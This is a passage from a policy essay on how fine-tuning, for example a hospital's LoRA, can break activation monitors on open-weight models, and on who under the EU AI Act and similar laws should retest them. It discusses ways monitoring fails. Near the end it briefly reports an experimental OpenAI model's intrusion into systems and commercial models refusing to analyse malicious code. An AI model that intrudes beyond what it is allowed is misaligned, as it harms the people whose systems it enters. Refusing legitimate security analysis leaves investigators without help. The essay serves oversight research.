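Both cards advise developers to run their own evaluations and add monitoring, and advise against medical use "without additional fine-tuning, domain-specific validation, and human oversight". A hospital that follows this advice will fine-tune the model, which is the step most likely to break a monitor that reads its activations. The hospital's validation will catch the damage only if it includes the monitor. The cards also suggest adding a separate moderation model such as Llama Guard. It reads text, so it doesn't depend on Inkling's activations, but it looks for harmful content and would probably pass a fluent summary with an invented dosage.

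### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act does not settle who is responsible after someone else modifies the model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission answers this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

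The Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

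For many language models, the Commission approximates training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. Someone who fine-tunes every weight would therefore need a third as many tokens as the developer used to reach the threshold. LoRA training still runs each text forward through the frozen weights and carries the error back through them, but it doesn't calculate how to change those weights. This leaves about 4 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, so a LoRA run would need about half as many tokens as the original training to reach the threshold.

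| Change to a model | Amount of training | Fraction of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b for a day on eight H100 chips | 192 chip-hours | 1/3,600 |
| cahlen's LoRA for Steerling-8B | 36 million tokens | 1/19,000 |
| The run that removed about 90% of RECAP's added readability | 131 million tokens | 1/760 |

The first row uses OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million H100-hours for the original training run. At the same efficiency, eight H100s would take ten years to reach a third of that. The last row assumes about 300 billion tokens for Pythia's original training. Pythia-160M is far too small for the law to treat as a general-purpose model, so that row only illustrates that a signal can almost disappear after a small fraction of the training that would make someone a provider.

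Steerling-8B may fall outside these rules too. The same formula gives about 6.5 × 10²² operations for its pretraining and mid-training, which is below the 10²³ threshold the Commission normally uses to classify a language model as general-purpose. The true figure may be higher, because Steerling-8B is a diffusion model and may need more operations per token than the formula assumes.

The threshold makes sense for the European Commission's purposes because it is fairly easy to check and spares small businesses the duties of a model developer. The Commission writes in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Lowering the threshold wouldn't do much to protect monitors, because the amount of training is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. A lower threshold would cover many harmless changes and could still miss a short LoRA run that breaks a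 monitor.

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has no specific duty to test a monitor. For most models, the modifier must document the change and the new training data and comply with copyright rules. For models with systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. This could include checking a monitor, but the guidelines don't mention monitorability.

The hospital may also have duties as the provider of an AI *system*. Anyone who builds a model into a system and puts it into service may be that system's provider, whatever the size of the fine-tuning run. For medical software, these duties seem more likely than the rules on models to require a test.

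Providers normally have to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. This removes one obvious way to warn those companies. A developer could try to require retesting through its licence. However, the Commission says open-source users must be free to modify the model without restrictions, so a developer that puts conditions on fine-tuning itself might lose the exemption. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms for high-risk uses, so a clause requiring a tested monitor for medical use might be acceptable, though this interpretation is untested.

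California's SB 53 instead counts total training operations, including any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model, and covers models above 10²⁶. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4% of that threshold, assuming the chip speed and 50% utilisation from one of the Commission's worked examples. A LoRA would add almost nothing to that total. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers of the most advanced models. Neither law appears to require anyone to retest a monitor after fine-tuning.

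### Following one modified copy

Suppose the hospital merges its LoRA into the model and sends the result to a cloud company, which runs it for a nearby clinic.

| | Original weights | Monitor | Test data | Reason to run the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Its own labelled examples, but no discharge notes | Its reputation, though it never sees the modified copy |
| Hospital | Yes, from its download | If the developer published it | Many notes, probably none labelled | Patient safety, if it knows the monitor may have failed |
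| Cloud company | If it learns which model the copy came from | If someone passes it on | None | Little, unless a customer asks |
| Clinic | No | No | Only the errors its doctors notice | Its own patients' safety |

The clinic has a strong reason to want the test but can't run it. The hospital is in the best position to run it, and the developer could supply the labelled examples the hospital lacks and warn it that the monitor needs retesting. Patient confidentiality also makes it easier to send the developer's test to the hospital than the hospital's notes to the developer.

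Labeling the test data takes the most effort. If a monitor catches 90% of invented statements, a test on 100 of them will usually show between 84% and 96%, which is precise enough to reveal a fall to 60%. But if only one summary in a hundred contains an invented statement, finding 100 means checking about 10,000 summaries, which takes more than 800 hours at five minutes each. Planting false statements in 100 correct summaries takes far less time. However, the monitor may respond differently to text the model didn't write, so this method works best as a check for severe damage, alongside a small sample of real errors.

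### Dividing the work

Publishing the monitor together with its test set takes the developer little effort and gives the hospital a first test, which it could run before and after fine-tuning to compare the results. A public test can end up in training data, so the developer should keep some examples private, and the hospital should add some from its own discharge notes.

Retesting after every change to the weights is safest, but some changes need less testing than others. Quantization rarely breaks probes, so a short check of hits and false alarms may be enough. Fine-tuning breaks them often enough to justify the full test each time. Whoever changes the weights should run the test, because others may not know about the change.

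A host can spread the cost of a private test over many customers' models. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that examines a customer's fine-tuning job, including the training data, and showed that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before the model goes into use. They were looking for malicious customers, but a service could test a monitor at the same point. A fine-tuning service has the model from before and after fine-tuning, and if the developer owns the service, as with Tinker, it can have the monitor too. Still, customers may prefer a cheaper host that skips the test, and a hospital that keeps everything on its own machines has no host to run it.

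The option that takes the least work is to make no safety claim for modified copies. A developer would publish the monitor's results with a note that they apply only to the exact weights it tested. This is honest, and it would stop the hospital from relying on a figure measured on a different model. But if everyone did only this, nobody would find out whether the monitor works on modified copies.

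I think the developer should publish the monitor, a test set and that note, and whoever changes the weights should either rerun the test or stop describing the model as monitored. That would put the duty on the party that knows about the change, regardless of how much computation the change took. A host or customer could ask for the result before using the model. A hobbyist who doesn't claim the model is monitored wouldn't have to run the test.

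### Open weights and outside inspection

Retesting would be easier if developers kept their weights private, since they could test a monitor each time they updated the model. But outsiders would have to trust the developers' results. Duan and Tsatsos could test probes independently only because they had the models' weights. A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can replace it without the customer's consent.

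Thinking Machines argues that open weights let people inspect and revise a developer's choices, and that they keep expertise from concentrating in a few companies. Open weights can also help in an emergency. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used a Chinese open model to investigate an intrusion by an experimental OpenAI model after commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

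The main objection is that nobody can take back a release. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't revoke access to gpt-oss or add safeguards to copies already downloaded. Likewise, a developer that finds a flaw in its monitor can publish a correction but can't make a hospital that uses the monitor install it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes opening models only when credible evidence shows that their risks can be mitigated. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also argues for stricter conditions as models become more capable.

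These conditions apply only to developers who accept them. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in August were open-weight models built in China. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere.

The inspection argument also has a limit, because researchers examine popular releases such as gpt-oss, but probably nobody outside the hospital will examine its fine-tuned copy. For private copies like this, it would help more if developers tested the monitor on a few typical LoRAs before release. They could learn which LoRAs are typical from a stage of hosted fine-tuning, like the one Thinking Machines proposes. Even the two weeks between Inkling and Inkling-Small would probably be long enough for the test.
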